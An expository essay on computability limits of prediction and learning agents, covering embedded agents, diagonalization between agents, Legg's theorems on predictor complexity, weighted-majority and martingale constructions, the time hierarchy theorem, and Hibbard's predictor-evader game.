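So far the environment has contained a copy of the agent, with the agent itself outside. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent itself inside. The environment must be universal, meaning it can simulate any algorithm, and local, meaning every part changes by the same rule and depends only on its neighbourhood. Conway's Game of Life is an example. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Given a suitable starting pattern, the grid can run any computer program.

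The agent is a finite region of such a world. Some cells hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues claim that an agent of this kind, whatever its size, is always limited relative to its environment because it cannot realise some sequences of inputs and outputs.

This may sound like a diagonal argument with the world as the avoider. The proof, however, never simulates the agent and reverses nothing. It counts states. Suppose the agent's internal state occupies ten two-coloured cells, which gives it $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. Ask it to output a 1 every 2,000 steps and 0 otherwise, while its input stays constant. During the 1,999 steps between two 1s it must return to a state it has already been in. From there it repeats the same cycle, so it outputs 0 forever and the next 1 never comes. (The published proof writes the bound as the number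 of cells, but the argument needs the number of states.)

The second half of the proof appeals to the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies formal languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. A machine with finitely many states can't check whether a string of 0s is followed by equally many 1s, because a long enough string has more 0s than the machine has states. A universal machine can, so a counting argument is again enough to separate these two levels. Diagonalisation is used higher in the hierarchy, to separate the problems that some always-halting program can decide from those where a program can only confirm the positive cases.

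Because the argument works by counting, it needs only a bound on the agent's size. No machine with at most 1,024 states and a constant input can produce the sequence with a 1 every 2,000 steps. This is closer to the per-bound claim than anything $D$ provides, but an agent that cannot produce a sequence may still do well in its environment. An agent in an otherwise empty grid, for example, may face a very easy task. A predictor that always guesses 0 is right in 99.95% of rounds on the sequence above, and an environment that sent a signal just before each 1 would remove the difficulty altogether.

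Lewandowski and colleagues also define a quantity called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but easy to describe given its past. They argue that an agent's size limits its interactivity, since a machine cannot generate behaviour much more complex than itself. Their argument is based on description length and, again, has no diagonal step. They also treat the whole record, including the inputs, as the agent's product. This is correct for an agent that observes only its own outputs, but an ordinary environment can supply inputs far more complex than the agent.

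Demski and Garrabrant make both a size argument and a diagonal argument about agents inside their world. The size argument is that "An agent can't fit inside its own head", because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, as large as the agent itself. The diagonal argument concerns a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it. No map of that road can be accurate, however large or detailed.

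### "Diagonalizing against" a weaker agent

On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, writers use "diagonalize" more broadly than for Cantor's construction. In *Diagonalization*, Habryka (2025) calls one agent strictly more competent than another if it can predict, using few resources, everything the other will do, including how the other will react to being predicted. The stronger agent can then diagonalize against the weaker one, which means treating it as part of the environment and searching for the action that leads to the best outcome. The stronger agent can exploit its predictions by making the weaker agent's forecasts wrong, but it can also exploit them in other ways.

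He argues that two opponents can't do this to each other. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose A predicts that B will play rock and therefore plays paper. If B predicts this, B plays scissors, which makes A's prediction wrong. The contradiction arises only if both players have definite moves to predict. If each plays every move with probability 1/3, both can know the other's strategy perfectly and neither can exploit it.

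For the weaker side, Habryka recommends the strategy with the best worst-case outcome, and he discusses three ways to make prediction harder: ignoring channels that the opponent controls, removing the opponent from one's surroundings, and acting erratically. One commenter objected that erratic behaviour backfires against an opponent who has already predicted it, and that sticking to a fixed protocol leaves less to exploit. Matching pennies supports the commenter when the erratic behaviour comes from a calculation that the opponent can repeat, but not when it comes from a coin flip that the opponent cannot see.

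Habryka traced the term to Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), where it has a narrower meaning. In Nesov's "diagonal step", an agent simulates a predictor before acting, and if the predictor reaches a conclusion about the agent's action, the agent does something else. An accurate predictor then can't reach any conclusion, so the step may prevent a prediction without making one false. An agent can apply the step to itself by running its own reasoning for a set number of steps and acting against any conclusion it reaches about what it will do.

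In a comment on Habryka's post, Nesov objected to picturing larger agents as containing smaller ones. He argued that agents can reason about each other without an infinite regress, and that there is probably no useful way to order them by size. If one agent diagonalizes against another, that doesn't show which is bigger, since an agent can even diagonalize against itself.

Nesov's 2012 post discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which greater power is a handicap. The predictor is weak enough for the agent to simulate, so the agent works out what is in the closed box and then takes both boxes, since that adds $1,000 either way. Even a weak predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. The powerful agent gets $1,000, while a simpler agent that reliably takes one box gets $1,000,000. Nesov suggested that the powerful agent should avoid deriving the prediction too early,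 but he left open whether this provably leads both sides to the better outcome.

Nesov is right that the ability to predict doesn't rank all agents. Two agents may each be unable to predict the other, or may each predict the other correctly if neither tries to make the other's prediction false. Running time allows a more limited comparison, because anyone with a deterministic agent's program and a bound on its running time can simulate it, given enough extra time. The program's length alone doesn't provide such a bound.

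## Proofs about program length: one environment against every shorter agent

For any given program length, a single computable environment can defeat every shorter agent, so the per-bound claim is true when "size" means program length. Legg proves this for predictors. For every $n$, there is a computable sequence that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits learns, and a program only slightly longer than $n$ bits prints it. The proof flips guesses as before, but the guesses now come from one predictor that draws on all the shorter ones.

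### Opposing the predictor with the fewest errors

The first environment has a finite list of total predictors. Before each round, it counts the errors each predictor has made so far and picks the one with the fewest, taking the earliest on the list if several are tied. It then emits the opposite of that predictor's next guess.

For example, let the list be "always 0", "always 1", "repeat the last bit" (starting with 0) and "flip the last bit" (starting with 1). The table shows the first eight rounds, with guesses and error counts in that order:

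| Round | Guesses | Predictor opposed | Bit emitted | Errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | always 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | always 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | flip | 0 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | always 0 | 1 | 2, 2, 3, 1 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | flip | 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | always 1 | 0 | 3, 3, 4, 2 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | flip | 0 | 3, 4, 4, 3 |
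| 8 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | always 0 | 1 | 4, 4, 5, 3 |

The sequence begins 10011001. After round 5, every predictor has two more errors than after round 1, and the last bit is 1 both times, so the calculation repeats every four rounds. Each of the four predictors will therefore be wrong half the time forever. A slightly longer predictor that guesses the bit from four rounds earlier is right from round 5 onwards.

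The same method works against any list of $N$ total predictors. While the lowest error count is $i$, each round adds an error to some predictor whose count is $i$. At most $N$ predictors have that count, so the lowest count rises within $N$ rounds. After $k$ rounds, every predictor has made at least $\lfloor k/N \rfloor$ errors ($k/N$ rounded down). In the example, this bound guarantees that each predictor makes at least two errors in eight rounds, and the lowest actual count is three. Hoefer, in *Learning and Correlated Equilibria*, proves an equivalent bound for a player who always follows the expert with the best record.

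### Leaving out the programs that never halt

To defeat every predictor shorter than $n$ bits, the environment needs a list of them. There are fewer than $2^n$ programs of this length, but not all are total, and the environment would stall if it waited for one that never halted. Legg's environment stores only $N$, the number of total predictors among these programs. Storing one bit per program to mark the total ones would take about $10^{301}$ bits for $n = 1{,}000$.

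Knowing the number helps as it would in a race. A timekeeper who knows that exactly 37 of 100 runners will finish can go home after the 37th. Without knowing the number, the timekeeper could never be sure that nobody else was coming.

Predictors are harder to check than runners, because a total program has to answer infinitely many inputs. Legg therefore repeats the test in every round. After $k$ bits, his combined predictor runs all programs shorter than $n$ on all strings of up to $k$ bits, a few steps each in turn, so that a slow program cannot block the rest. It stops when $N$ programs have answered all of these strings, which always happens because the $N$ total predictors answer every input. The combined predictor then copies the guess of whichever of these $N$ programs has made the fewest errors.

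Some of the $N$ programs may not be total predictors. For example, a program might answer every string of up to 50 bits but run forever on a longer one, and it might finish the test before a slower total predictor does. But there are only finitely many such programs, and each fails at some string length, so from some round $r$ onwards the $N$ programs are exactly the total predictors shorter than $n$ bits. The counting argument then shows that each of them errs infinitely often.

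The combined predictor is total, so flipping its guesses gives a computable sequence $\omega$. The program for $\omega$ contains fixed instructions and the number $N$, which takes up to $n$ bits, plus about $2\log_2 n$ bits to mark where the number ends. For $n = 1{,}000$, the number and its end marker take about 1,020 bits. If the fixed instructions take another 300, one environment of about 1,320 bits defeats every predictor shorter than 1,000 bits. A hard-coded agent of about 1,620 bits predicts the same environment perfectly.

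Legg writes $\dot K(\omega)$ for the length of the shortest predictor that learns $\omega$. In this notation, his Theorem 6.1 states that for every $n$ some computable $\omega$ satisfies, up to a constant at each step,

$$n \le \dot K(\omega) \le K(\omega) \le n + O(\log n)$$

where $O(\log n)$ stands for a quantity that grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$.

The theorem proves that the environment exists, but no program can construct it from $n$ alone. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. If a fixed program could turn $n$ into the environment, the environment's program length would be a constant plus a small multiple of $\log n$. Its hard-coded agent would be almost as short, so for large $n$ an agent far shorter than $n$ bits would predict the environment perfectly. To build the environment, a designer therefore needs $N$ or some equivalent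 information in addition to $n$.

The result also holds for agents that act. The environment can show the bits as observations and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action equals the next bit. A deterministic agent's actions and rewards follow from its program and the bits, so a short wrapper turns it into a predictor. Any sequence that defeats all predictors shorter than $n$ bits therefore defeats all deterministic agents shorter than $n$ minus the length of the wrapper.

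### Forcing errors in nearly half the rounds

The guarantee of $\lfloor k/N \rfloor$ errors is very weak for long lists. Suppose the environment opposes a thousand predictors in turn, and each predictor guesses 0 in the rounds when it is opposed and 1 in all others. The environment then emits 1111…, so each predictor is right 99.9% of the time.

Opposing a majority vote is much more effective. Each time the environment does the opposite of what the majority predicts, at least half of the voters are wrong. If only predictors that have never erred may vote, each round removes at least half of them, so all thousand predictors in a group of that size have erred after ten rounds. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, credit Barzdin and Freivalds with earlier work on this kind of vote. The weighted majority algorithm keeps every predictor in the vote but reduces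 a predictor's weight each time it errs.

Give each predictor a weight of 1, and multiply the weight by $1-\varepsilon$ after each of its errors, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1/2. The combined predictor makes the guess that has more total weight behind it. Let $M$ be the number of errors the vote makes, and $m_i$ the number made by predictor $i$. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, prove that, on every sequence and for every $i$,

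$$M \le 2(1+\varepsilon)\, m_i + \frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon}$$

They present this as a guarantee for someone who predicts by voting: the vote makes at most about twice as many errors as the best predictor. An environment can use the same inequality in reverse. If it flips every vote, then $M = k$ after $k$ rounds, and solving for $m_i$ gives

$$m_i \ge \frac{k - 2\ln N/\varepsilon}{2(1+\varepsilon)}$$

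This lower bound follows from their theorem but is not part of it. The total weight starts at $N$ and is multiplied by at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ in every round, because at least half of it was behind the wrong guess. A predictor with few errors would therefore end up with more weight than the whole list, which is impossible.

With $N = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is $(10{,}000 - 138.2)/2.2 \approx 4{,}482.7$, so every predictor errs at least 4,483 times. Opposing the predictor with the fewest errors guarantees only ten errors each. Littlestone and Warmuth's sharper bound raises the guarantee from 4,483 to 4,803 for the same $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the guaranteed error rate closer to one half in the long run. No environment can force every predictor's error rate above one half if the list includes both "always 0" and "always 1",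 because one of these two is right at least half the time.

With a few more fixed instructions, Legg's combined predictor can use the vote too. Every deterministic predictor shorter than $n$ bits then ends up about as accurate as a coin toss, which is a much stronger defeat than making infinitely many errors. The change matters most for large $n$. There are up to about $10^{301}$ predictors shorter than 1,000 bits, so the $\lfloor k/N \rfloor$ bound might not guarantee even one error per predictor until that many rounds have passed. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the vote guarantees about 448,000 errors per predictor in a million rounds.

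These rounds must be counted from round $r$, when the last program that isn't a total predictor stops answering. $r$ can be enormous, because a short program can answer like a total predictor until some other short program halts and then stop, and no computable function of $n$ bounds how long that takes. An environment that stored the exact list of total predictors would work from the first round, but it would be far longer.

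### Why these environments must be slow

A sequence with a long program can still be easy to learn. Legg gives the example of a long irregular string followed by 0s forever. Its shortest program can be as long as one likes, but a predictor that always outputs 0 learns it. If the irregular string repeats forever instead, the sequence isn't much harder to learn, because a short predictor can look for the shortest repeating block that fits the bits so far. A sequence with high $\dot K$ must require information that no short predictor can extract from the bits.

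Such a sequence also takes extremely long to compute. Legg's Lemma 6.2 gives a single predictor of fixed length that learns every sequence for which some program prints the $k$-th bit within $2^k$ steps, for all sufficiently large $k$. After seeing $k$ bits, the predictor runs every program of up to $k$ bits for $2^{k+1}$ steps each and keeps those that have printed the observed bits and at least one more. It then predicts the next bit printed by the first of these programs in a fixed order.

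Let $q$ be a program that prints the sequence within the time limit. Once $k$ is large enough, $q$ is always among the programs the predictor keeps. A program earlier in the order can still cause a wrong guess, but the next bit then rules that program out permanently. Only finitely many programs come before $q$, so the wrong guesses eventually stop.

The proof works for any computable time limit fixed in advance, such as $2^{2^k}$, not just for $2^k$. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* states the lemma in this general form. For each limit, there is a predictor of some fixed length that learns every sequence generated within that limit, so any environment that defeats all agents up to that length must exceed the limit infinitely often. As the agents to be defeated get longer, their environments must eventually exceed any given computable time limit.

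Each of these environments has a computable running time, but no short program can compute an upper bound on it. If an $L$-bit program computes such a bound, then a predictor of about $L$ bits plus a constant can learn the sequence. So for an environment that defeats every predictor shorter than $n$ bits, $L$ must be at least about $n$.

Hibbard uses the lemma to argue that the difficulty Legg found comes entirely from sequences that take too much computation to generate. He cites physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed no more than $10^{120}$ elementary operations. Since $2^{400}$ is larger, Hibbard concludes that the predictor with the $2^k$ limit can learn any sequence our universe can generate. In his view it is an elegant universal predictor for the physical world, although it would take too long to run there. He leaves open whether an efficient predictor could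 do the same.

Hibbard's conclusion needs a further condition, because learning only means that the errors stop eventually. The predictor may make one error for every program that comes before $q$. If $q$ has 1,000 bits, that could be more errors than any physical sequence has bits. Littlestone and Warmuth report a voting method by Barzdin and Freivalds that largely removes this problem. It makes only slightly more than $\log_2 i$ errors when the $i$-th function on an infinite list is always right. Applied to a list of all programs, each cut off at the time limit, it should make about a thousand errors for a 1,000-bit $q$ that respects the limit from the start. A short predictor could then learn such sequences from a realistic amount of data, but it would still need an unrealistic amount of time.

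### Learning every simple sequence

Theorem 6.1 concerns one sequence that many predictors fail to learn. Legg also asks how long a single predictor must be to learn all sequences with programs of at most $n$ bits. He calls this set of sequences $\mathcal{C}_n$ and the set of predictors that learn all of them $P_n$.

His Lemma 4.2 shows that a predictor of about $n$ bits is enough, and the proof uses another count, the number $h$ of programs of at most $n$ bits that print infinite sequences. After seeing $k$ bits, the predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits until $h$ of them have each printed $k+1$ bits. It then guesses the next bit from the first of these that matches the observed bits. Programs that stop printing eventually fall behind, so after some round only the $h$ programs with infinite sequences remain. Any two different sequences disagree at some position, so eventually only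 the true sequence matches. Storing $h$ takes about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits.

Theorem 4.3 shows that no predictor can do this with much less:

$$p \in P_n \;\Rightarrow\; K(p) \ge n - c$$

Flipping each of $p$'s guesses produces a sequence that $p$ fails to learn. The program for this sequence is at most $c$ bits longer than $p$. Since $p$ learns everything in $\mathcal{C}_n$, the sequence is not in $\mathcal{C}_n$, so its program must be longer than $n$ bits. If $c$ is 300, a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to 10,000 bits must be at least 9,700 bits long.

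This lower bound depends on the requirement that a predictor halt on every history, including histories that never arise in $\mathcal{C}_n$. Without that requirement, a program that stores only $n$ is enough, and its length is a constant plus a small multiple of $\log n$, far below $n$. The program runs all programs of at most $n$ bits until one of them has printed the observed bits and one more, then guesses that extra bit. On any sequence in $\mathcal{C}_n$ the search always succeeds, and each wrong guess permanently rules out a program, so the predictor makes fewer than $2^{n+1}$ errors.

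The flipping construction fails against this program. Each flip rules out at least one more of the finitely many programs, until none is left. The search then runs forever, so the environment never emits its next bit and the program doesn't count as a computable agent.

*On the Complexity of Computing Gödel Numbers* (2023) cites a slogan by Hoyrup and Rojas that the only useful information a program adds to the sequence it represents is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The short search program works because it contains such a bound. Without one, no general algorithm can read an arbitrary computable sequence and settle on a correct program for it. The remaining bits in Legg's predictor, which encode $h$, make it halt everywhere outside $\mathcal{C}_n$ but don't help it learn anything in $\mathcal{C}_n$.

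### Predictors that no proof can identify

Legg's Theorem 7.1 states that for any formal system of axioms able to express "$p$ belongs to $P_n$", there is a number $m$ such that, for every $n$ above $m$, the system proves no true statement of this form. Predictors in $P_n$ exist for every $n$ by Lemma 4.2, but the system can't confirm that any particular program is one of them when $n$ exceeds $m$.

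The proof uses a program that searches through all proofs in the system until it finds one that some $p$ belongs to $P_n$, then prints that $p$. Suppose the search instructions and the axioms take 600 bits. For $n$ near 1,000, writing down $n$ adds about 18 bits, so the printed $p$ has a program of at most 618 bits. But by Theorem 4.3, with $c = 300$, any program for $p$ must have at least $n - 300$ bits. These bounds contradict each other when $n$ exceeds 918, so for any such $n$ the search never finds a proof.

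The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives a similar proof that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, the smallest number whose complexity is at least $m$ would have a description of $2\log m + c$ bits, which is impossible for large $m$.

Legg states his theorem for any consistent system, meaning one that never proves a statement and its opposite. But his proof also assumes that the statement the search finds is true, and a consistent system can prove false statements. The theorem should therefore require a system that proves no false statements of this form. This is a small correction, since mathematicians generally believe that the standard axioms meet the condition. Legg estimates that $m$ would be "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, but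 gives no calculation.

The same reasoning applies to the environments of Theorem 6.1. Suppose a system could prove, for some large $n$, that a particular computable sequence defeats every predictor shorter than $n$ bits. A short program could then search for the proof and print the sequence. An agent built from that program would be shorter than $n$ bits and would predict the sequence perfectly, contradicting the proof. So for large $n$, the system cannot prove that any particular environment defeats all shorter agents, even though one does.

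### Must powerful agents be complex?

Legg concludes that only very complex algorithms can be powerful predictors, even with unlimited time and data, and that elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction "simply do not exist". In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (2008), Legg, Poland and Zeugmann restate the theorems and infer that there is "no hope" for an implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data.

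The conclusion follows if a powerful predictor is one that halts on every history and learns every sequence in $\mathcal{C}_n$ for large $n$, but not under weaker, more practical standards. The predictor from Lemma 6.2 is short, and it learns every sequence that anyone could generate within $2^k$ steps per bit. Legg attributes the problem to sequences that take an extreme amount of computation to generate. An agent that failed on all of those and learned everything else would be weak by his definition, but nobody could compute enough of such a sequence to observe the failure.

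"Complex" can also mislead, since a program can be long without being intricate. The predictor in Lemma 4.2 consists of a short search procedure and one very long number, $h$. Legg takes three paragraphs to describe the procedure and prove that it works for every $n$. I would call that an elegant theory with one unknown constant. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that a powerful agent must be made of many parts or hard to understand, although one that also has to be fast may well have to be both.

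Legg's claim about discovery has a similar gap. He writes that beyond a certain complexity it is impossible to find any of these algorithms using mathematics, and he expects very general predictors to be developed mainly by experiment. Theorem 7.1 rules out only a proof that a given program belongs to $P_n$. We can still prove substantial guarantees about a specific program, such as that the predictor in Lemma 4.2 works if its number $h$ is correct, or that a predictor learns every sequence within some time limit.

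We can also have an object without being able to prove that we have it. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, as *Algorithmic information theory* shows by counting, but a fixed set of axioms can prove this for only finitely many strings. Predictors in $P_n$ are much harder to find by chance than such strings, since a random guess at $h$ has a chance of roughly one in $2^{n+1}$ of being right.

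Experiments can't close this gap. A predictor belongs to $P_n$ if its errors eventually stop on every sequence in $\mathcal{C}_n$, and no finite test can show that they have stopped for good. A predictor that makes no errors in the first million rounds might err in every later one. Experiments and mathematical analysis can both find predictors that do well on the sequences people care about without having to establish membership in $P_n$.

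Both conclusions extend to reinforcement learners, with the same limits, when the class of environments includes the prediction tasks. Legg suggests restricting the resources of both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences. If only the generators have a time limit, the predictor from Lemma 6.2 learns every sequence they can produce. Prediction becomes difficult again once the predictors have a time limit too.

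## Proofs about running time: one environment against programs of every length

One computable environment can defeat every agent in a class, however long the agents' programs are, if the class is listable, meaning that a single program can print all its members. Agents that share a time limit form a listable class, so the per-bound claim holds for running time as well as program length. The environment needs more time than the agents, but its program can be very short.

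### Why a list is enough

Suppose a program prints the total predictors $p_1, p_2, p_3, \ldots$ The environment flips the guess of $p_1$ in the first round, then the guesses of $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the next two rounds, then those of $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ in the next three, and so on. The environment's simulations all halt because the predictors are total. It flips each predictor's guess infinitely often, so each predictor errs infinitely often.

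Suppose a predictor may take at most $t(k)$ steps after seeing $k$ bits, for example $k^2$. We can turn any program into such a predictor by running it on the history for $t(k)$ steps and guessing 0 if it hasn't answered by then. The resulting predictor always makes a guess, even if the original program never halts. Doing this to every program in turn lists all the predictors that respect the limit, whatever their length. The environment therefore doesn't need to determine which programs halt, the step that took most of the effort in Legg's proof about program length.

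A second listable class contains every program that the standard axioms of mathematics prove to be total. A program can list them by searching through all proofs, and if the axioms prove only true statements, every program on the list is total. So one computable environment defeats every agent that the axioms prove to be total. The hard-coded agent for this environment is also total, but the axioms cannot prove that it is. If they could, the agent would be on the list and the environment would defeat it.

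The method cannot cover all total programs, because no algorithm can list exactly those programs. No computable environment defeats every agent, since for each such environment there is an agent with the right actions hard-coded.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The best-known diagonal argument about running time proves the time hierarchy theorem, from *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965). The theorem shows that programs can solve more yes/no problems when they have more time. The proof uses a diagonal program, which receives the text of another program, $n$ bits long, runs that program on its own text for $t(n)$ steps, and gives the opposite answer. This takes somewhat more than $t(n)$ steps, because the simulation also has to keep count. The diagonal program disagrees with every program that finishes within $t(n)$ steps when the input is that program's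 text, so none of them solves the same problem.

The failures this guarantees can be extremely rare. A program could be wrong on its own text and right on almost everything else. Padding the text with unused instructions produces infinitely many inputs on which the program is wrong, but these can still be a tiny fraction of all inputs. The environment that opposes predictors in turn has the same weakness. It opposes $p_1$ in only 141 of the first 10,000 rounds, so the accuracy of $p_1$ over those rounds could be as high as 98.6%, and the guaranteed share of errors shrinks as the game goes on.

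The theorem also concerns programs that receive only the question, whereas a predictor sees all the earlier answers. A sequence can be slow to compute from scratch but easy to guess most of the time, for instance if each bit usually repeats the one before.

### Opposing a pool of gamblers

Opposing a majority vote forced much higher error rates on a finite list of predictors. That method gave every predictor the same starting weight, but an infinite list needs unequal starting weights to keep the total finite. The method is easiest to follow if we think of the weights as money.

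Each clocked program has a gambler who follows its guesses. Gambler $i$ joins in round $i$ with a stake of $2^{-i}$, so the first $k$ gamblers play in round $k$. Each round, every gambler bets a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of his money on his program's guess at even odds, which multiplies his money by $1+\varepsilon$ if the guess is correct and by $1-\varepsilon$ if it is wrong. The environment adds up the bets and emits a bit on which the gamblers' pooled money does not grow. Such a bit always exists, because the pool would lose on one bit exactly what it would gain on the other.

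The table shows four rounds in which each gambler bets half his money and the environment emits 0 after a tie. To avoid fractions, the stakes are \$16, \$8, \$4 and \$2. The programs are "always 0", "always 1", "repeat the last bit" and "flip the last bit", and the last column gives the gamblers' money in that order.

| Round | Money behind 0 | Money behind 1 | Bit emitted | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
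| 1 | always 0 (\$16) | none | 1 | \$8 |
| 2 | always 0 (\$8) | always 1 (\$8) | 0 | \$12, \$4 |
| 3 | always 0 (\$12), repeat (\$4) | always 1 (\$4) | 1 | \$6, \$6, \$2 |
| 4 | always 0 (\$6), flip (\$2) | always 1 (\$6), repeat (\$2) | 0 | \$9, \$3, \$1, \$3 |

Betting never increases the pool, so money enters it only through the stakes of new gamblers. Since $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \ldots = 1$, the pool never holds more than 1, and neither does any single gambler. Gambler $i$ can therefore never multiply his stake by more than $2^i$. If his program has made $c$ correct guesses and $m$ wrong ones since he joined, then

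$$(1+\varepsilon)^c\,(1-\varepsilon)^m \le 2^i$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $i = 20$, the program can be right in at most 5,319 of the first 10,000 rounds after its gambler joins. Over longer periods, the maximum share of rounds that any program on the list can get right falls towards 52.5%. For general $\varepsilon$, this limit is about $1/2 + \varepsilon/4$.

The ceiling drops to one half if each program has many gamblers, the first betting 1/2 of its money each time, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. If a program's accuracy kept exceeding 50% by some fixed margin, however small, one of its gamblers would grow rich without limit, so no program on the list can do this. If each program also has gamblers who bet against it, its accuracy can't keep falling below 50% by a fixed margin either. It therefore converges to 50%, and reversing the program's guesses doesn't help.

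The environment does all this by emitting the same fixed sequence to every agent, without seeing any of their guesses. If each action that matches the next bit earns a reward of 1, the sequence also holds time-limited agents that act to half the available reward.

A long program can do well for a very long time before the environment defeats it. There are about $2^L$ programs of up to $L$ bits, so if the list goes in order of length, the gambler for a 100-bit program may not join until about round $10^{30}$. No fixed sequence can avoid such delays, because a program can store the sequence's first million bits, look up each one quickly, and be right in all of the first million rounds.

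### What the environment costs

In round $k$ the environment runs $k$ programs for $t(k)$ steps each and adds up $k$ amounts of money. If $t(k)$ is at least $k$ and is quick to compute, this takes about $k \cdot t(k)$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Printing bit $k$ from scratch requires playing through all the earlier rounds, which takes about $k^2 \cdot t(k)$ steps. If each agent may take $k^2$ steps in round $k$, the environment needs about $k^3$ for that round. In round 1,000, that is a million steps for an agent and about a billion for the environment.

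The environment's program contains only the instructions for this procedure and for calculating $t$. If these take 500 bits, a 500-bit environment eventually holds even trillion-bit programs to 50%, provided they run within the time limit. Without a time limit, an environment that defeats every program shorter than $n$ bits must be about $n$ bits long. The 500-bit environment can be so short because its hard-coded agent, though also short, is too slow to be in the class.

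The environment needs more computation to defeat agents that toss coins. A program with time for $t(k)$ steps can make up to $t(k)$ tosses, so the environment may have to simulate $2^{t(k)}$ outcomes to find the probability of each guess. It can then let a gambler bet in proportion to how far that probability is from one half. The sequence is still computable, and the agent's average chance of a correct guess cannot stay above one half by a fixed margin.

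### Slow predictors learn the same sequence

With $t(k) = k^2$, a program can print the $k$-th bit in about $k^4$ steps, which is fewer than $2^k$ once $k$ is large. By Legg's Lemma 6.2, one short predictor learns every sequence this easy to compute, including this one. Legg's predictor is far too slow to be in the class, so there is no contradiction. After 100 bits, it needs more than $10^{60}$ steps for its next guess, while the limit is 10,000. The hard-coded agent needs only about $10^8$ steps, but that also exceeds the limit.

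Any predictor that learns the sequence must exceed the time limit in almost every round. We can make two versions of such a predictor that are cut off at $t(k)$ steps, one guessing 0 when it runs out of time and the other guessing 1. Both versions are on the list (or can be added), so neither has an accuracy above 50% in the long run. Both are right whenever the original predictor finishes in time, and exactly one is right whenever it doesn't. Their accuracies therefore add up to 100% plus the share of rounds in which the original finishes in time. Since the sum cannot stay above 100%, that share must shrink to zero.

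When the predictors also have a time limit, as Legg suggested, the gambling construction shows that giving the environment only about $k$ times as much time per round is enough.

### Resource-bounded measure

Complexity theorists use the same construction to measure how much of a class a set of problems takes up. Jack Lutz introduced the theory, called resource-bounded measure, in 1992. Its basic object is the martingale, a betting strategy in a fair game. If $d(w)$ is the gambler's money after the bits $w$, fairness means that

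$$d(w) = \frac{d(w0) + d(w1)}{2}$$

A martingale succeeds on a sequence if, for every amount of money, its winnings exceed that amount at some point. A set of sequences has measure 0 in a class if one martingale, computable within the time limit that goes with the class, succeeds on every sequence in the set that belongs to the class.

Lutz (2011) proves in *Resource-Bounded Measure* that no such martingale can succeed on the whole class. If one could, the theory would be trivial. Given a martingale, he builds a sequence in the class by always adding the bit on which the martingale's money does not grow. He calculates the money only approximately, but he halves the permitted error in each round, so the total error stays below a fixed amount.

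To apply this to yes/no problems, let the $k$-th bit of a sequence be the answer to the $k$-th possible input. That input is about $\log_2 k$ bits long, so time polynomial in $k$ is exponential in the length of the input. Polynomial-time martingales are therefore used to define measure in the class E, the problems solvable in at most $2^{cn}$ steps on inputs of $n$ bits, for some constant $c$. Lutz reports in *The Quantitative Structure of Exponential Time* that the class P of problems solvable in time polynomial in $n$ has measure 0 in E, while E itself does not.

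If all the gamblers join at the start, their pool is also a martingale, and it can be computed in polynomial time when $t$ is a polynomial. It succeeds on every sequence that some program within the limit keeps predicting with accuracy above 50% by a fixed margin. The set of all such sequences therefore has measure 0 in E. In this sense, almost every sequence in E defeats all fast predictors, as the constructed one does.

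Lutz also reports a theorem by Mayordomo that is much stronger than the time hierarchy theorem. For almost every problem in E, a polynomial-time program that may reply "don't know" but is never wrong can give a definite answer on only finitely many inputs. The hierarchy theorem alone would allow definite answers on nearly all inputs. The theory is still in use. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) works with a finer scale called dimension, which ranks sets by how fast a gambler's money can grow on them.

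### Evaders that watch their opponent

No fixed sequence can keep both "always 0" and "always 1" below 50% accuracy, but an environment that reacts to the agent can. Hibbard studies a game in which a predictor and an evader each choose a bit at the same time in every round. The predictor wins the round if the bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Each side sees the other's earlier choices.

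His Proposition 1 has two halves. For any computable time limit $f$:

- one predictor eventually matches every evader that respects $f$, and does so in every round from some point onwards;
- one evader eventually escapes every predictor that respects $f$, again in every round from some point onwards.

The winning predictor works like the one in Legg's Lemma 6.2, except that in round $n+1$ it searches all evader programs of up to $n$ bits and gives them its own past guesses as input. Hibbard obtains the winning evader by flipping this predictor's output. The evader identifies its opponent from the opponent's past guesses and then outputs the opposite of the opponent's next guess.

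Hibbard's evader improves on the avoider in Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven. That avoider could outcalculate weaker predictors but had to know which one he faced, whereas Hibbard's evader starts out knowing only the time limit and learns the rest by playing.

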